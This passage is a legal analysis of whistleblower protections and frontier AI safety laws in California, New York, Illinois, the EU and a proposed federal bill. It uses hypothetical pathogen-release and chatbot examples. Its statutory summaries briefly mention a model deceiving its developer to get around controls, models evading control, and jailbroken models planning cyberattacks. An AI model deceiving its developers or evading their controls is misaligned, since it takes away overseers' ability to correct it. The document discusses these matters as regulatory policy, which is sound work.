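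*Standley* supports the strict reading. The Federal Circuit (2017) ruled against an employee who had warned that the country's ability to detect nuclear blasts in space was declining. The court explained in *Etzel* that he had not shown that the harm was "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future". His claim failed even though few harms are graver than a nuclear attack. Unlike in the release example, however, he apparently had no figure for the probability, whereas someone who can support an estimate of 1 in 10,000 has at least defined the risk.

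The best argument for the employee comes from Congress's example of the nuclear engineer. Three years earlier, in 1975, the government's Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. An inadequate cooling system would raise that chance, but a meltdown could still be very unlikely in any given year. If Congress wanted to protect that engineer, it cannot have meant to exclude every improbable disaster. Some later decisions also help the employee. In one, the Federal Circuit let a claim go ahead from an employee who had objected that people without the right training might take over safety management for the transport of nuclear weapons.

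Given the stated numbers, a court would probably still reject the release example, because the 2008 opinion is more explicit than an example in a committee report. The employee would have a better chance if she disclosed an existing defect rather than a probability. In *Braga* (1992), a designer of body armour revealed that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. The Board protected his disclosure, although the armour would fail only if an enemy's mine exploded. A researcher could similarly report that the filter meant to block help with pathogens had failed a third of the company's own tests.

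### Trade secrets, contracts and unfounded reports

Employers have some good reasons to want limits on these laws. The institute points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's employee to obtain the rival's model weights and technical secrets. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

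These are mainly arguments against public disclosure, and New York's law already addresses them by protecting only reports to supervisors and public bodies. California also makes an exception for trade secrets, according to Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government office or hotline for reports about AI, so that officials can protect the information and pass it to someone who can use it.

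Federal trade secret law does not fully protect even a careful employee. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected *violation of law*. If a tester in New York sends a regulator confidential results about a dangerous but lawful model, Section 740 forbids her employer to fire her, but the federal immunity does not apply, so the company might sue her for revealing its secrets. She could argue that the lawsuit was illegal retaliation, but she would be taking a considerable risk.

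Contracts can have a similar effect. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or else lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised to remove those terms. The institute notes that American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but that an employee may stay silent because she cannot be sure a court will refuse. Unlike British law, Section 740 does not expressly make these agreements void.

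Companies also worry about reports with no basis. An alarming claim about a model could delay its release or damage the company's reputation before anyone has checked whether it is true, and probabilities as small as those in the release example are difficult to disprove. New York and the EU have rules that address this concern without requiring the employee to be right about the danger. New York's requirement to tell a supervisor first gives the company a chance to correct a misunderstanding. A court there can also order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if her lawsuit had no basis in law or fact. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

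Bommasani and colleagues' final report supports clear protections for whistleblowers in California, but an earlier draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful dangers only where the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would give companies a reason not to adopt strong safety policies, because each new commitment would give employees something else to report. They suggested that California instead use the federal test of a substantial and specific danger. That test would protect the tester in the institute's example if she could show that misuse was likely enough, but under the *Chambers* factors it might still exclude a well-supported warning about a rare catastrophe.

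## What laws written for AI add

California adopted a version of that test in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, and Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its definitions. The EU's AI Act already had rules for the most capable models.

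Because these laws name AI, a court no longer has to decide whether a model is a substance, an article for use at work or a hazard of someone's job, though questions remain about how large the harm must be, how it must come about and who may report it.

### Fifty victims in a single incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

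California's SB 53, like British law, requires the risk to be "material" but gives no number, so courts must decide how probable the harm has to be. None appears to have interpreted the requirement yet. HSE's disaster criterion starts at a death toll similar to SB 53's but also sets a frequency.

The release example fits the rest of the definition well. A thousand deaths is far above the threshold, and help with a biological weapon is the first item on the list. The risk can qualify even though a criminal would have to misuse the model, a point that has divided American judges in environmental cases. The developer could still argue that 1 in 10,000 a year is too remote to be material. The best reply is that every event on the list is unlikely in any given year, so the definition would cover almost nothing if a risk had to be probable to be material.

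SB 53 also weakens an argument that could help a developer under British law, which is that criminals could have got the same assistance elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". Developers therefore can't rely on this exclusion by citing each other's models, though they can cite a textbook. A developer might still argue that its own model did not materially contribute to the harm.

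The chatbot example falls outside the definition for two reasons. It causes twice as many deaths a year as the threshold requires, but they arise from separate conversations, not a single incident. Wrong advice about drug doses is also not one of the three listed activities. The example would still be excluded if the chatbot killed 100,000 people a year. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, criticises the single-incident rule for this reason. It also notes that the definition leaves out cyberattacks and murders that a human directs a model to commit, whatever their scale.

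So SB 53 covers a risk with 0.1 expected deaths a year but not one with 100, which means it does little about diffuse harm. That is defensible if other laws deal with ordinary products that harm people one at a time. California passed one such law in 2025, SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### Promises and reports instead of a limit on risk

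SB 53 does not require developers to keep risk below a specified level. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. That same month, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies that Californian and EU rules govern.

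A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. It must then follow that framework. If it does not, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature.

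This is much weaker than the British duty to do everything reasonably practicable. Even if another month of testing would remove the risk in the release example, SB 53 requires the developer to wait only if it had promised that testing in its framework. A vague framework contains few promises that a company could break. A company could publish an estimate that its model had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an outbreak and still release the model without breaking SB 53, provided its framework allowed that.

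The reporting rules fill one gap by covering developers' internal use of their models. British law that could apply to AI mostly does so at deployment. In California, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers must also report a *critical safety incident* to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have happened already: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls,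 outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report it only if its models had deceived OpenAI in this way.

It is also unclear what a report would achieve. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

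### Which employees may warn of a danger

SB 53 protects a *covered employee*, one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a catastrophic risk that poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. She can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She is protected even if the developer has broken no law, a protection that section 1102.5 of the Labor Code did not give the tester who warned about a biological weapon.

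A whistleblower who alleges retaliation has to show only that her disclosure contributed to the developer's action against her. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent her from making the disclosure.

Probability is again the difficulty in the release example. "Specific and substantial danger" is the federal test for civil servants with the adjectives in reverse order, and the judges in *Chambers* asked how likely the harm was and how soon it might occur. A California court that copied those factors could find a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm insufficient. But the legislature tied the danger to a catastrophic risk. Such risks are usually improbable and have no expected date, so the section would protect hardly anyone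 if the harm had to be likely and near.

Reporting a violation of SB 53 is easier, and section 1102.5 protects every employee who does so, covered or not. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who has seen the actual results can compare them with the summary.

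Exactly who is covered is unclear. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The definition excludes contractors, and the California Legislature's analysis shows that this was deliberate, since an earlier version protected them.

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees raise concerns anonymously. Employees need only good faith to use that channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. As LawAI points out, an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

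### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought it too vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed a rewritten version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The rewriting of New York's bill matters for unlikely disasters. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the earlier version as narrower than California's law because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The release example would almost certainly have failed that test. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead uses California's "foreseeable and material risk", with the same 50-victim threshold, single-incident requirement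 and three-item list.

New York gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. This is a registration rather than a licence, because officials do not have to find the model safe before accepting the statement.

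The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York arguably needed one less, because Section 740 of its Labor Law already protects employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of victims. An employee worried about a danger like the one in the chatbot example is therefore better protected in New York than in California.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak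 framework could pass.

SB 315 copies California's protection for covered employees but leaves out the rules on burden of proof and legal fees. It also creates no private right to sue and sets no penalty for retaliation. An employee fired in retaliation would probably have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act of SB 315's own state, which the bill preserves.

### Harm at scale under the EU's AI Act

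The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering diffuse harm. Article 3(65) defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

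A hundred deaths a year among 100 million users could count as foreseeable harm to public health at scale, at least if enough users were in the EU. The developer could best argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker chatbots can also give bad medical advice. That objection doesn't apply to the release example, because only a very capable model would give a criminal much help with a pathogen.

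The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. Kodama and Chen explain that this generally applies to companies that have used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's threshold. Many companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. It requires them to manage four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chatbot's wrong drug doses do not fit any of these, so in practice the Code may direct attention away from such harm even if the Act covers it.

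The Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident are two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A single death counts as a serious incident, but a company can report only the deaths it can connect to its model. In the chatbot example, nobody knows which hundred users died because of the chatbot, so the company might have no individual death to report.

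Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, this protection became enforceable in August 2026 for employees whose contracts are under EU law, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Code at the same time. An employee still needs a breach to report, but because the Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, a developer that ignores a serious danger may be committing one. The employee could then report the danger as a failure to mitigate it. SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks doesn't help her in the same way if the framework is weak.

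| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Duty to reduce the risk | Only as the developer's framework provides | As in California | As in California | Yes, for systemic risks |
| Release example | Covered if the risk is foreseeable and material | As in California | As in California | Probably covered |
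| Chatbot example | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable |
| Clause preserving other law | Section 5(c) | Section 1424 | Section 30 | Article 2(9), for consumer protection and product safety |

### The proposed federal whistleblower law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect more AI workers than SB 53 does. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that the bill would protect reports about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, and no contract could waive these rights.

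They give the example of a company whose tests show that a jailbroken model can plan cyberattacks that would cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases it with safeguards that staff think are easy to evade. SB 53 might not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the damage could fall short of $1 billion and a human would direct the attacks. The federal bill has neither limit. It also would not require the deaths caused by the chatbot to come from one incident, although the employee would still need specific evidence of the danger.

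The bill may not add much in the release example. Bullock and Arnold expect it would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A well-supported estimate of 1 in 10,000 is not speculation, but the wording is the same as in the federal cases where courts treat improbable harms with suspicion.

According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay under the bill. As of June 2026, the page listed no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced. That July, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) proposed amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warning that the bill could leave out contracted evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

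### What the new laws imply about the old ones

A developer accused under an older statute could cite this legislation in its defence, arguing that nobody would have needed SB 53 if the British duty to the public or the American general duty clause already covered catastrophic AI risks. Bullock and Arnold lend this argument some support. They thought it highly uncertain whether the company in their example was breaking any law, and they quote a 2024 open letter in which AI workers complained that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

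American courts sometimes reason this way. In *FDA v Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco under its general powers over drugs and devices, partly because Congress had since passed several tobacco-specific laws. But in *Massachusetts v EPA* the Court rejected a similar argument about greenhouse gases, because nothing Congress later did conflicted with EPA's power to regulate them.

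The argument that a new law shows a gap in an older one is weaker for AI because different legislatures wrote the laws. California's legislators in 2025 had no special knowledge of what Parliament meant in 1974 or Congress in 1970. Even within one state, a new law need not mean that the old one had a gap. Illinois already protected employees who in good faith reported a substantial and specific danger, but its legislature still wrote a separate protection for AI staff.

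The preservation clauses also count against the argument. All three states provide that the new duties add to duties under other law and do not relieve anyone of them. Complying with SB 53, for example, does not excuse a developer from California's criminal law on concealed dangers. The drafters also displaced other rules when they wanted to: SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, and SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

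These clauses preserve only the duties that already existed. If the law on concealed dangers never covered AI models, section 5(c) of SB 53 does not extend it to them. A court would still have to decide whether each older statute applies by interpreting its own words, and the new laws should make little difference to that decision.

Laws written for AI could make more difference to the evidence. In a British case without an injury, the prosecutor has to identify the particular risk and show where the precautions fell short. A risk summary published to comply with Californian law might help identify the risk, and a safeguard promised in the developer's framework but never installed might show where the precautions fell short. The most revealing documents would be harder to get, because California exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and covered employees' disclosures from its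 public records law.
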